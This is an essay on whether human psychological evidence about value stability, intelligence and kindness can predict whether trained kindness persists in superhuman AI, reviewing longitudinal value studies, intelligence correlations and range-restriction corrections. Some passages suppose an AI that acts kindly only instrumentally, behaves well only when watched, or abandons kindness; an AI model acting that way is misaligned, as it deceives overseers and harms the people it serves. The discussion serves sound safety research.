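# Limits of human psychological evidence for predicting superhuman AI values

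## The argument from human lives to superhuman AI

A superhuman AI is one far more capable than any person at most kinds of thinking. AI developers already try to train their systems to be kind and honest, but whether such values would still guide a system after it became superhuman is an open question in AI safety. Some people look for an answer in human lives. Children learn to share and to comfort each other, and many are still considerate at forty, when they know and can do far more than they could at six. Perhaps an AI's kindness would also last as the AI grew more capable.

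These people hope for value persistence, which means that a value continues to influence what an agent does as the agent learns, reflects or becomes more capable. A value can persist even when behaviour changes a great deal. For example, a girl who hugs a crying classmate may grow up to be a surgeon who sits down to explain an operation to a frightened patient. The same concern may motivate her, though almost everything about how she helps has changed.

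"Kindness" also needs a definition that covers how the strong treat the weak, since a superhuman AI would be more powerful than people. A comment in the online discussion *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* gives a usable one, which is caring about "whatever weak agents happen to actually exist". The commenter measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources that it would spend on helping weak agents get what they want.

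### The premises

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who thinks the inference is wrong, sets out a version of it in *Niceness is unnatural*, with the warning that he may be misdescribing his opponents. A young mind grows up among other agents who have desires of their own. Playing nicely brings it rewards, crossing the others brings it trouble, and one common result is that it takes kindness into its core goals, much as people do. Soares's opponents hope that developers could steer a young AI to the same place. With a claim about later growth added, the argument has four steps:

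1. People acquire kindness partly through reinforcement.
2. Many people keep their kindness as they become more capable.
3. AI systems acquire values in a relevantly similar way.
4. So kindness that developers train into an AI will probably survive great gains in capability.

Reinforcement is learning from reward, in which whatever a person did or thought just before something good happened becomes more likely to recur in similar circumstances. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, gives an example. Someone tells a joke, a friend smiles, the smile activates the joke-teller's reward system, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke. After enough such moments, the person has what could be called a value of friendship.

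*Value Internalization* (2024), a paper on learning from social reward, cites differences between societies as evidence of learning. For example, food that is painfully spicy to people in one place is what people elsewhere need for a meal to have any taste. But the paper also says that many desires are innate, and that learning itself requires some inborn motivation and machinery. *Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli, 2025) mentions two kinds of learning that psychologists have studied as sources of values: social learning and conditioned reinforcement, in which something that regularly accompanies a reward becomes rewarding itself. None of this is about kindness in particular, and a taste for chilli is very different from concern for strangers, but the word "partly" makes premise 1 a weak claim that needs little support.

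Premise 2 is less clear, because "more capable" can describe someone who has gained abilities over a lifetime or someone who is more able than other people. Psychologists study the second kind of difference using general intelligence, or g, the statistical factor behind the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Suppose a study found that people with high g were kinder on average. That would not show that people stay kind as they gain ability, because the study compares different people, and the argument requires evidence about how the same person changes over a lifetime.

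Much of premise 3's appeal comes from the term "reinforcement learning", which also names a method for training AI that makes behaviour more likely when reward follows it. But two processes could both use reward and still differ in what makes kindness last, so whether the premise is true depends largely on what "relevantly" means.

Even someone who accepts all three premises has to extrapolate to reach the conclusion, using a pattern within the range of the data to predict what happens outside it. The data come from people, whose gains in capability are far smaller than the gains the conclusion is about.

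### Where the argument can fail

The objection from range concerns that jump in size. Nearly everyone is within four or five standard deviations of average intelligence, and a child's mind grows only to an adult human level. Human lives can show what happens to kindness within that range, but a pattern could hold throughout it and still fail at higher levels of intelligence.

Premise 3 assumes that people and AI systems are alike, and there are two objections to this. One is that AI systems may lack the architecture nearly all people share, meaning the brain structures, drives and learning rules that evolution gave the species. *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), describes human minds as a "small and fairly tight cluster" in the space of possible minds. The political theorist Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to other people, but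 under a microscope their brains would show the same layers and types of neuron. If kindness depends on something in that shared architecture, the same rewards might produce something else in a mind without it.

Besides having a different architecture from the human brain, language models are trained in a way that differs from any child's upbringing. In pretraining, they learn to predict a vast amount of mostly human text. They then go through reinforcement learning, with rewards that developers choose. Even a perfect copy of a human brain might turn out strangely if it were trained this way.

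Premise 2 also has problems, because people can behave kindly without having kind values. Norm enforcement through reward, punishment and gossip can keep a selfish person polite for decades. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because the village would hear of any cheating has not internalised a norm of honesty. She would have if she did the same for a passing stranger when nobody could ever find out. Soares lists people's skill at spotting cheats and those who only pretend to care as part of the evidence for the view he rejects. This skill helps explain why humans benefit from really caring about others. It also means that human kindness has always existed among watchful equals, which a superhuman AI might not have.

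The "many" in premise 2 may reflect a selection effect, a pattern that comes from how cases entered the data and not from the process under study. For example, a journalist might interview eminent scientists about their charitable giving and find most of them generous. If those who had grown ruthless declined to be interviewed, the articles would overstate how many eminent scientists stay kind.

These objections make human lives a weaker guide to how an AI would behave, but they don't show that its kindness would fade. An AI could behave well even if it lacked everything that makes people kind. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* compares such an AI to image classifiers, which may be reliable enough for practical use even though they misclassify doctored pictures that would fool no person.

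### The orthogonality thesis

Critics of the inference often cite the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom set out in the same paper. It holds that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An AI could be brilliant in this sense and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis allows for exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

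The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky explains it in *Orthogonality Thesis*, a wiki article he edits with others, as the claim that "there exists at least one possible agent" with a given combination of intelligence and goals. He adds that this need not hold for every design or every way of building agents.

Suppose psychologists tested ten thousand adults and found a correlation of 0.3 between kindness and g. This would not count against the orthogonality thesis, because a clever and cruel agent could still be possible, even if such people were rarer in the sample. Even a correlation of 1 would not refute the thesis. A correlation of zero would not prove it either, since humans cannot show which combinations are possible at levels of intelligence that no human has. One brilliant and cruel person proves that the two traits can go together at that person's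 level of intelligence, which is a single point on Bostrom's graph.

The argument from human lives is about what will probably happen to an AI that developers have trained in a certain way. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* separates the claim that few pairings of intelligence and motivation are impossible from the claim that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any motivation. Only the claim about likelihood would threaten the argument from human lives, and it does not follow from the claim about possibility. A forty-storey tower with only stairs is possible, for example, but that is no reason to expect one, since tall buildings nearly always have lifts. The claim about possibility does rule out the bolder argument that great intelligence guarantees kindness.

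A defender might hope that intelligence reliably leads to moral values, even if it doesn't guarantee them. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to the moral features of a situation may depend on each other, so that developers could not easily get high intelligence without moral sensitivity. Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, accepts that this is consistent with the orthogonality thesis. He replies that a system could understand morality without caring about it, and might write excellent ethics papers while its only goal is to make paperclips. Dung leaves open whether developers could train a wide range of real-world skills using any reward they chose. He also allows that intelligence and final goals may vary independently in AI but not in people, in which case even a very strong correlation between them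 in people would be a poor guide to AI.

One argument that values persist does not rely on evidence from human lives. An agent that wants something has a reason to keep wanting it, because a future self with other goals would do less to bring it about. Yudkowsky's example is Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people. *Humans tend to get kinder as they get smarter or wiser*, a page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same reasoning to argue that an AI that wanted only tiny titanium cubes would not swap that goal for friendship or justice, because the swap would not produce more cubes. The page answers "Probably not" to the question of whether AIs would grow kinder as some people do.

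But by the same reasoning, an AI would preserve kindness as well as it would preserve a goal about cubes, if kindness was one of its final goals to begin with. Soares doubts that it would be, because an AI might learn to act kindly only as a means to something else. He also doubts that kindness would last in an AI with a jumble of competing drives. Such an AI might notice that it is kind to the person in front of the camera and indifferent to people far away, and resolve the conflict by dropping kindness altogether. The Gandhi argument applies poorly to this case because it assumes an agent that already knows what it wants.

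### Extrapolating outcomes and studying mechanisms

People can use human evidence to predict an AI's values in two ways. They can note that kindness usually lasted in humans and expect the same of AI, or they can ask which rewards, inborn traits and kinds of company led humans to care about others. Similarly, doctors who find a village where people live to a great age would be gambling if they expected the same of the next village. If they learned what in the villagers' diet protects their hearts, they would have some idea of where else to expect long lives and how to bring them about.

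Alex Turner and Quintin Pope (2022) argue for studying the mechanisms by which people come to care about each other, because humans are the only known general intelligences that do. They say they are not extrapolating from outcomes by arguing that because people turn out tolerably kind, a somewhat superhuman AI will too.

The objections above affect the two uses differently. If kindness turned out to depend on features of the brain that AI systems lack, the extrapolation would fail, but researchers studying mechanisms would have learned something about what an AI would need to be kind.

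### Why the inference feels natural

Many people connect intelligence with goodness without any argument about upbringing. In *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (2026), the psychologists Simon Myers and Jim Everett tested whether people infer a machine's morality from its intelligence. They ran nine studies with 3,895 participants in total and preregistered each one, putting their plans on record in advance.

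In one study, 695 people read about either a man named Tom or an AI named OmegaAI. The text described the agent as extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality, and participants rated what they expected it to be like on seven-point scales. They expected the more intelligent agent to be more moral, whether it was Tom or OmegaAI. In another study, with 739 people, Tom started with very low intelligence and took a pill that made him superhumanly intelligent, while OmegaAI became more intelligent through a breakthrough in machine learning. Morality ratings rose after the boost in intelligence, and they rose more for the AI.

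Myers and Everett asked separately about moral competence (knowing the norms, foreseeing good and bad results, explaining judgements) and moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, to help and to be fair), because participants might have meant only that a clever agent knows right from wrong. They also told participants to think of intelligence purely as the ability to achieve one's goals, which is close to Bostrom's definition. Competence ratings rose most, but motivation ratings rose too. The boost raised the AI's perceived motivation about twice as much as Tom's, relative to how much individual answers varied (effect sizes of 1.07 and 0.56). When a further 365 people judged directly how much the boost would change each quality, the difference between Tom and the AI disappeared.

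In that last study, participants expected the boost to make both agents more trustworthy but also more dangerous. Across the nine studies, higher intelligence sometimes raised the perceived danger of AI, sometimes lowered it and sometimes made no difference.

It is less clear why people think this way. One possible explanation is the halo effect, the tendency to assume that someone with one good quality has others. Myers and Everett doubt that this fully explains the results, because a boost in morality raised ratings of intelligence more than a boost in intelligence raised ratings of morality. People may also apply to machines what they believe about each other. Humans depend on cooperation, so ignoring morality is often unwise, and intelligence and morality may go together in people to some extent. But this doesn't easily explain why the effect was stronger for the AI in some studies. Participants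 may also have assumed that OmegaAI's makers would make it ethical, but the story mentioned only a breakthrough in intelligence, and this assumption can't explain the effect for Tom, who is human.

In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Steven Byrnes argues that a human social instinct he calls Approval Reward makes kindness seem natural. He argues that the same instinct makes it seem normal and good for a person's values to change over the years, which is in tension with any confidence that kindness will last.

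The participants were mostly British and were judging imaginary agents. Earlier work by Koverola and colleagues (2022) suggests the opposite, since participants associated superhuman ability from brain technology with immorality. More importantly, Myers and Everett did not ask whether an AI that started out kind would stay kind. Their results help explain why the conclusion can sound right before anyone has examined the premises, but they don't show whether it is true.

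Participants may be roughly right about the AI systems now in use. Myers and Everett cite growing evidence that more capable models agree better with human moral intuitions. They attribute this to deliberate safety training, and note that capable models without it do not show the same agreement. But they go too far in concluding from the orthogonality thesis that an AI's intelligence should be no guide to its goals. The thesis only concerns which agents are possible, so it cannot establish whether intelligence and goals are correlated in the AIs people build. If the companies with the most capable models also do the most safety training, capability is a clue to good behaviour until somebody releases a capable model without that training.

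## What studies of people show about lasting values and intelligence

Psychologists have tracked some people's values for up to 26 years and have compared the values of people with higher and lower scores on intelligence tests. Both kinds of research are relevant to premise 2, the claim that many people stay kind as they become more capable.

### Two measures of whether values last

Suppose a psychologist rates four friends' kindness out of ten when they are 15 and again when they are 35. The table shows two possible outcomes.

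| | Age 15 | Age 35, if all grow kinder | Age 35, if they change places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Ben | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Cleo | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Dev | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | 7 | 5 |

Rank-order stability is how well people's order on a trait at one time predicts their order later. Psychologists measure it as a correlation, where 1 means the early scores predict the later ones perfectly and 0 means they don't predict them at all. Mean-level change is a shift in the group's average. If all four friends grow kinder by two points, rank-order stability is 1 and the average rises from 5 to 7. If they change places as in the last column, the average stays at 5 but rank-order stability is 0. Dev was the kindest at 15, but by 35 he is less kind than Ana, who was the least kind at 15.

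Neither number quite measures whether values persist. If all four friends lost most of their kindness at the same rate, their order would stay the same and rank-order stability would still be 1. If all four were very kind at both ages and differed only slightly, small changes could reorder them and bring the correlation down to 0, even though all of them stayed kind. Premise 2 is about whether people remain kind, so a correlation is useful only alongside the averages.

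### How much values change in adolescence

In one of the longest studies, *A 20-Year Stability Analysis of the Study of Values*, David Lubinski, David Schmidt and Camilla Benbow (1996) retested 203 gifted adolescents after 20 years. The questionnaire covers six broad interests, including a "social" one that is roughly love of other people, and is scored so that a higher score on one means a lower score on the others. The average correlation between the two tests was .37. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 62 of every 100 people in the top half on a value as teenagers were still in the top half 20 years later, compared with the 50 expected by chance.

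Some of that movement comes from measurement error in the questionnaire rather than changes in the people. Suppose the same teenagers had taken it twice in a fortnight, too soon for their values to change, and their two sets of answers had correlated at .70. Dividing .37 by .70 gives about .53, which would be a better estimate of how stable the values themselves were. Even .53 leaves room for a great deal of change. The .37 is also an average over all six interests, so love of other people may have been more stable or less stable than the average.

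Most newer studies use a theory by the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranges ten basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values are easy to pursue together, and opposite values tend to conflict. Benevolence (concern for the people close to you) and universalism (concern for everyone and for nature) are neighbours. Schwartz calls this pair "self-transcendence", and power and achievement lie across the circle from it. Universalism is closer to the kindness that people would want from a superhuman AI, since someone can be devoted to her friends but indifferent to strangers.

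In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026) followed 465 high-school students, three quarters of them boys, from age 15 to 18. They used a version of the theory with 19 narrower values. Correlations over the three years ranged from .30, for wanting to choose one's own actions, to .56, for obeying rules. These teenagers' standing relative to one another therefore changed about as much in three years as it did for some of Lubinski's in twenty, although the questionnaires differ too much for a close comparison.

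The students' average priorities also changed. Benevolence became less important relative to their other values, while power over people and care for nature became more important. This doesn't necessarily mean they cared less about their friends. Suppose a girl is as loyal to her friends as ever but discovers at 16 that she enjoys being in charge. Power is now a bigger share of her priorities and benevolence a smaller one. But relative importance matters a lot when two values conflict, for example when she can only become team captain by spreading a rumour about a friend.

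Vecchione and colleagues also compared each student's whole ranking of the 19 values at different times. The average correlation was .66, but part of this comes from what teenagers have in common. If nearly all of them rank friendship above social status, even two strangers' rankings will look alike. After removing the typical ranking, the researchers found a correlation of .45 for what was distinctive about each student's ranking.

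Children whose values were less coherent at the start of a study changed them more over the following years, according to *Value incoherence precedes value change* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2024). A boy who thinks it is extremely important both to obey the rules and to do whatever he likes, for example, has less coherent values than a boy who clearly prefers one of these. The paper combined 13 samples from seven cultures, with 7,126 children and teenagers aged 6 to 18 at the start, and the pattern held equally at all ages. The researchers suggest that conflicting goals are hard to live with, so a child who has them is more likely to shift between them.

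This has some bearing on Soares's worry that an AI with a jumble of drives might resolve a conflict by dropping kindness. In children, conflict between values seems to come before change. But the finding is only about how much values change, and a conflicted child might well settle on kindness and give up something else. Careless answers could also produce part of the pattern, because a child who ticks boxes at random will look incoherent the first time and will seem to have changed by the second.

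### How values change in adulthood

Daniel and colleagues studied children because, they write, adults' values are highly stable. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues argue in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (2023) that this common view is wrong. Much of the earlier evidence came from studies that lasted only two or three years, or that compared young and old people at a single moment. If seventy-year-olds value tradition more than twenty-year-olds do, they may have come to value it as they aged, or they may have grown up in a more traditional time.

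Smallenbroek and colleagues used two German studies that repeatedly surveyed the same people. One followed 1,209 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers from 1999 to 2017, starting at an average age of 28. The other was a survey of the general population, from which they used data on 19,566 people over 26 years, starting in 1990 at an average age of 21. In both groups, all the values they measured were still changing up to age 40. As people aged, self-transcendence, security and tradition became more important to them, while power and success became less important.

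Of all the findings in these studies, the rise in self-transcendence is the most favorable to premise 2. It appears in ordinary Germans as well as in peace activists, who might be expected to care about others. Smallenbroek and colleagues also describe a Dutch study by Leijen and colleagues, which followed people aged 16 to 84 for 12 years. Values changed in every generation, but most among the youngest adults, whose benevolence and universalism both increased.

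But the questions about caring were rather crude. In the general survey, self-transcendence meant helping others and being socially and politically active, so a man who joined a political party at 35 could raise his score without becoming any kinder. The participants were also all born within about a decade of each other, so events in Germany around the time they reached 40 could have changed them as much as getting older did.

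Daniel and colleagues cite the same Dutch study as evidence that adults' values are stable. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because an adult's values can change too slowly to notice over three years and still be quite different after twenty. Daniel and colleagues suggest that adults tend to keep values that help them function in their surroundings, and that migration or a terrorist attack can change those values. If so, adults' values are stable partly because their lives are. For example, a woman with the same job, husband and neighbours at 50 as at 35 has had few reasons to change her values.

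All of these researchers rely on what people say about themselves, which is a problem because nearly everyone would like to seem kind. But Daniel and colleagues cite studies in which children's stated values matched their behavior in experiments and their classmates' descriptions of them.

### Intelligence and concern for others

These long-term studies don't show whether intelligence is related to kindness. To study that, psychologists mostly compare people with different levels of general intelligence, or g. Two recent comparisons seem to contradict each other.

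In *Cognitive Ability and Personal Values*, Anglim and Marty (2024) studied 15,552 Australian adults who took intelligence tests and a values questionnaire when applying for a job. People with higher general intelligence valued benevolence, universalism and making their own choices more, and security, tradition and conformity less. In a news report on the research, *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds*, Hedrih (2024) notes that all of these links were weak.

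Zakharin and Bates (2025), in *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, found almost the reverse in two studies with 1,320 people. Their questionnaire covered six "moral foundations", the concerns people draw on in judging right and wrong. Two, care and equality, protect individuals. The other four (loyalty, authority, purity and rewarding people in proportion to what they contribute) are supposed to hold groups together. People with higher g scored lower on all six. The coefficients were −.19 and −.18 for the pair that protects individuals, and −.24 and −.25 for the other four. A coefficient of −.18 is small. If it is read as an ordinary correlation, about 44 of every 100 people with above-average g would be in the top half for care and equality, compared with 50 if g made no difference.

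The opposite signs might come from how the researchers scored the answers. For example, Dan and Eve might rate the importance of caring for others and of respecting tradition from 1 to 5. Dan, who tends to agree with everything, gives both a 5. Eve gives caring a 4 and tradition a 2. Dan's absolute score for caring is higher. But psychologists who use Schwartz's questionnaires usually subtract each person's average rating from their ratings, to find out which values matter most to that person. Dan's average is 5, so his relative score for caring is 0. Eve's average is 3, so hers is +1. If Eve is more intelligent than Dan, intelligence goes with less concern for others on absolute scores and more on relative ones.

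Relative scoring also makes some results impossible. Each person's relative scores add up to zero, so if g goes with higher scores on some values, it has to go with lower scores on others. Researchers using relative scores could not find that intelligent people care less about everything, even if it were true. The moral foundations questionnaire doesn't have this restriction. *The impact of shared sense of agency and moral dispositions*, which used the same questionnaire to study dishonesty between groups, describes it as 36 items rated on a five-point scale, with a separate score for each foundation, so a person can score low on all six.

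A rough check supports this explanation. In Zakharin and Bates's results, people with higher g scored lower on all six foundations, but the drop was larger for loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality than for care and equality. Subtracting the drop shared by all six leaves care and equality slightly higher among more intelligent people and the other four slightly lower. This is the same direction as in the Australian results, where benevolence rose with g and tradition fell. So the two datasets may agree, if Anglim and Marty used relative scores in the usual way. Analysing both datasets with both raw and relative scores would settle the matter.

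Even if scoring explains the difference in sign, it doesn't explain why more intelligent people gave lower ratings on every foundation in the British studies. They may care less about morality, an explanation Zakharin and Bates call the Morality Suppression Model. In *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*, Dolan (2025) suggests this could be because analytical thinking dampens the quick emotional reactions behind many moral judgements. Or they may just agree with fewer statements. *Can you tell people's cognitive ability level from their response patterns* cites several studies in which people with lower cognitive ability were more likely to agree with statements whatever the content. On a questionnaire where agreeing always raises the score, this habit would make less intelligent people look more moral on every foundation.

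The two teams also measured different kinds of ability. Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skill people build up through learning, from fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. According to Hedrih, the links with benevolence and universalism in the Australian data came entirely from crystallised intelligence. The British tests used verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning problems, which probably depend less on knowledge. Reading a lot may expose people to more reasons to care about strangers in a way that skill at number puzzles does not.

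Relative scores are often more useful for predicting what an agent will do. The previous section defined kindness as the share of its resources that an agent would spend on helping weaker agents, and an agent's priorities determine that share. But relative scores would not show a general loss of feeling. If a man's concern for everything fell equally, his priorities and relative scores would stay the same.

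In both studies, more intelligent people cared less about authority and tradition, whichever scoring method was used. This gives little support to premise 2, because a person can reject authority out of compassion or selfishness.

### Compassion in personality tests

Personality tests give another measure of kindness. Agreeableness, the tendency to get along with others, is one of the five broad traits psychologists use to describe personality. It includes compassion (concern for other people) and politeness (following the rules of good conduct). In *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, Stanek and Ones (2023) combined results from hundreds of studies to estimate how each trait correlates with general mental ability. The correlation was −.01 for agreeableness (375 samples, 329,621 people), .00 for politeness and .26 for compassion.

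The figure for compassion depends on a single survey, so it is weak evidence that intelligent people are kinder. Project Talent, which tested American high-school students in 1960, supplied about 99% of the 357,568 people in that estimate. Stanek and Ones also published the results without it, in *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*. The correlation for compassion then falls to −.01, based on 16 samples with 3,021 people. The table compares the two sets of estimates for compassion and some other traits.

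| Trait | Correlation with general mental ability | Without Project Talent |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | −.01 | −.01 |
| Politeness | .00 | .00 |
| Compassion | .26 | −.01 |
| Industriousness | .32 | .13 |
| Orderly habits | .17 | −.03 |
| Sociability | .10 | −.01 |

Chance has very little effect on an average over Project Talent's 350,000 people, but a large sample doesn't correct a bias that affects everyone in it. Compared with the smaller survey, Project Talent shows higher correlations between intelligence and several attractive traits, including hard work, tidiness and sociability. The brighter students may really have been better in all these ways. Or they may just have been better at describing themselves in a good light, or the students who struggled with reading may have given more haphazard answers. Any of these would raise the correlation for compassion, but only the first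 would mean that the brighter students were kinder.

*Of Anchors & Sails*, the book to which these tables belong, cites the figure of .26 and says that compassion generally goes with higher ability. It proposes that helping people outside one's family earns goodwill that an able person can use later. This may be true, but the correlation it is meant to explain is near zero in the other samples. For fluid intelligence, where Project Talent makes no difference, the correlation with compassion is −.07 across 42 samples. The most reasonable reading is that intelligence has little or no connection with compassion in people, though a modest positive link remains possible for some kinds of ability.

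### Intelligence, crime and social attitudes

Crime is a more objective measure than a questionnaire, though not committing crimes is only a small part of being kind. People with lower IQs are more likely to break the law. *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort* (2015) examines the shape of this relationship among Finnish males born in 1987, using nine measures of offending from official records and tests of verbal, mathematical and spatial reasoning.

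In the Finnish data, each step up in ability goes with roughly the same drop in offending, though there are some signs of a bend at the very lowest and highest levels. The same overall correlation could have arisen if very low ability led to crime but everyone else offended at about the same rate. In that case, the difference between an IQ of 110 and one of 125 would tell you nothing about offending. The Finnish pattern is better evidence for premise 2 than one that flattened out early. But clever men may avoid crime because they have good jobs to lose or can get what they want legally, rather than because they are kind.

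Two other studies followed people over time and measured their social attitudes. *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* used data on 7,070 people from a representative sample of Britons born in 1970. Those with higher general intelligence at age 10 were more likely at 30 to be antiracist, socially liberal and in favour of women working. Educational qualifications accounted for part of the link, and occupational social class for none of it. *Is Progressive Ideology on the Test?* followed 2,769 people from age 17 into early adulthood. Higher intelligence predicted a larger shift towards nontraditional attitudes among people with more education, but not among those who never went to college.

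If intelligence alone led to these attitudes, it should have done so outside college too. The authors suggest that college may steer bright students towards progressive views because these students quickly learn what it teaches. An equally bright student at a college that taught contempt for outsiders might learn that just as quickly. Antiracism is close to concern for strangers, but other attitudes in these studies, such as trust in the political system, have little to do with kindness.

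### Moral reasoning and moral conduct

There is good evidence that children get better at thinking about right and wrong as they grow up. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg gave people moral dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug he can't afford to save his dying wife. He was more interested in their reasons than in their answers. A young child might say that the man will go to prison, an older one that a good husband would do it, and an adult might talk about respect for the law or the value of a human life. Kohlberg treated these kinds of reasons as stages that people go through in a fixed order.

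*A Longitudinal Study of Moral Judgment* (Anne Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues, 1983) followed 58 boys who were 10, 13 or 16 at the start, interviewing them every three or four years for 20 years. With few exceptions, they moved up through Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning in order. More advanced reasoning was associated with greater age, more education and higher IQ.

This is some of the clearest evidence that a moral ability grows with general ability, but the moral ability in question is an ability to reason. In Myers and Everett's terms, it is moral competence, not moral motivation.

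Better reasoning can improve a person's behaviour without making them care more about others. *Intelligence and Moral Development* (2025), a review of research since 1941, retells the story of Mac, a young man in a juvenile corrections centre who swore at a staff member when she tried to inspect his bag. The bag held irreplaceable photographs of his grandmother, which he was afraid of losing. His peers in the group pointed out that he had thought only about his own side and had no reason to assume she would take the photographs. Mac already cared deeply about somebody, but he had to learn to consider another person's point of view. The same lesson could help a kind but thoughtless person a lot, while a person with no concern for others might use it to lie more effectively.

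It is harder to say how much moral reasoning improves behaviour in practice. In *The Moral Judgment of Juvenile Delinquents*, Geert Jan Stams and colleagues (2006) combined 50 studies and found that young offenders' moral reasoning was 0.76 standard deviations below that of other people their age. (One standard deviation is 15 points on an IQ test.) So the average law-abiding teenager reasons at a higher level than about 78% of young offenders. But this comparison doesn't show whether the lower-level reasoning came before the offending, and life in an institution might hold back a teenager's moral reasoning.

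A stricter test is to measure people's moral development and then see who reoffends. Eveline van Vugt and colleagues (2011), in *Moral Development and Recidivism*, did this with 19 studies of 15,992 offenders. More mature moral development went with less reoffending, but the correlation was only .11, so it accounted for about 1% of the variation in reoffending. The effect is probably larger in the general population, because the people in these studies had all committed crimes and may have been more alike than people in general. Both figures are only a rough guide to kindness in everyday life. They suggest that moral reasoning affects what people do, but that many other things matter more.

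### What the data establish about people

Premise 2 is true in a modest form. The average German or Dutch adult seems to care at least as much about others at 40 as at 25. Most people gain experience, money and authority over those years, and this does not seem to make them crueller on the whole. Among adults of the same age, the very intelligent are probably about as compassionate as everyone else. This counts against the idea that intelligence makes people either less kind or kinder.

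However, people's values change fastest between 6 and 18, when their ability to reason also grows most. Fluid intelligence usually peaks in early adulthood, so the Germans whose concern for others rose during their thirties were probably no better at solving new problems than they had been at 25. The evidence that kindness lasts comes mainly from people whose reasoning ability had stopped growing. Growing ability may not be what makes children's values change, because they also change schools, go through puberty and meet new friends. To separate these causes, researchers would have to measure ability and kindness repeatedly in the same children and check whether kindness changed most in those whose ability grew fastest. The British and American studies of attitudes come closest, but they relate a person's intelligence to later attitudes, not growth in intelligence to changes in kindness.

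The averages also hide large individual changes in both directions. With a correlation of .37 over 20 years, many people end up far from where they started, even if the group as a whole grows kinder. This matters less in a society, because kind people can make up for those who have become callous. It would matter more to a developer with only one superhuman AI, who would need to know whether that AI would be like Cleo, who was kind at 15 and kinder at 35, or like Dev.

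## How far the human range of intelligence can be extrapolated

All the evidence in the last section comes from within the human range of intelligence. Psychologists often want to know about a wider range of people than they have tested, and they have a standard correction for this. The correction doesn't work for superhuman AI, but the reason it fails shows what someone has to assume to predict an AI's kindness from human data.

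### Correcting for a narrow sample

Range restriction is the distortion of a correlation that occurs when a sample covers only part of a variable's range. Tall people are generally better at basketball, for example, but height is a poor guide to who is the best player on a professional team, because nearly everyone on the team is tall.

Suppose intelligence and kindness correlate at .20 among all adults, and a researcher tests only people in the top 1% for IQ. Half of them are within four points of the cut-off at 135, so the SD of IQ in her sample is less than 5 points, compared with 15 among all adults. Because their IQs differ so little, she will find a correlation of only about .06.

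Larger correlations shrink too. Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, calculate how selection affects a test that correlates .50 with performance among all applicants. If the army accepts the top half on this test, the correlation among those it accepts is .33. If it accepts only the top 5%, the correlation is .21. A slightly worse test, with a correlation of .45 among all applicants, looks better in the same top 5% because the army didn't use it to choose anyone, so its correlation falls only to .30.

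Psychologists correct for this with a formula known as Thorndike's Case 2, which Revelle, in *Correct correlations for restriction of range*, gives as:

R = r(S/s) / √(1 − r² + r²S²/s²)

Here r is the correlation in the narrow sample, s is the SD of test scores in that sample, S is the SD in the wider population, and R is the estimated correlation in the wider population. In the IQ example, r is .063 and S/s is 15/4.7, or about 3.2. The top of the fraction is then about .20 and the bottom about 1.02, so R is about .20, which is the true value.

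The formula works because selecting people by IQ doesn't change the average difference in kindness associated with each extra IQ point. The correlation falls only because IQ varies very little in the selected group, while kindness still varies for other reasons. The researcher can estimate the slope of the line and the scatter around it from her narrow sample, then calculate what the correlation would be if IQ varied more.

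For this to work, the relationship must be a straight line across the whole population, with equal scatter around it at every level of IQ. The researcher must also have selected people only by IQ and must know the SD in the wider population.

Real data often break these conditions. Gross and Fleischman, in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, used the test scores of 913 schoolchildren to make six data sets, none of which had both a straight line and equal scatter. They simulated selecting from 90% down to 20% of the children, and compared the corrected correlations with the true ones for all 913. When they selected partly on a different test, the corrected correlation was off by up to 14% if they kept 90% of the children, and by up to 37% if they kept 70%. In one data set, where the line grew steeper and the scatter smaller towards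 the top, the correction overshot so much that the uncorrected correlation was nearly always closer to the true one.

Selection by a single test score is also rare. Hunter, Schmidt and Le argue in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings* that most samples are narrow for indirect reasons, for example because only certain kinds of people volunteer. Case 2 corrects too little for such samples, and they estimate that earlier reviews therefore understated the correlation between mental ability and job performance by about 25%.

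Selecting people by the outcome also distorts the slope of the line, as well as the correlation. Dunbar and Linn show this in a simulation of 5,000 people with a true correlation of .60. Keeping only the half with the best outcomes lowers the correlation to .41 and flattens the line. The studies of reoffending in the last section had a similar weakness.

Even when all the conditions hold, a corrected correlation is less certain than the original. Dunbar and Linn give the example of 100 people whose scores vary only a third as much as the wider population's. Correcting the correlation in this sample from .19 to .50 doubles its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance in who was tested. The researcher would need to test about 328 more people to make up for the lost precision.

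### Why the correction can't reach superhuman AI

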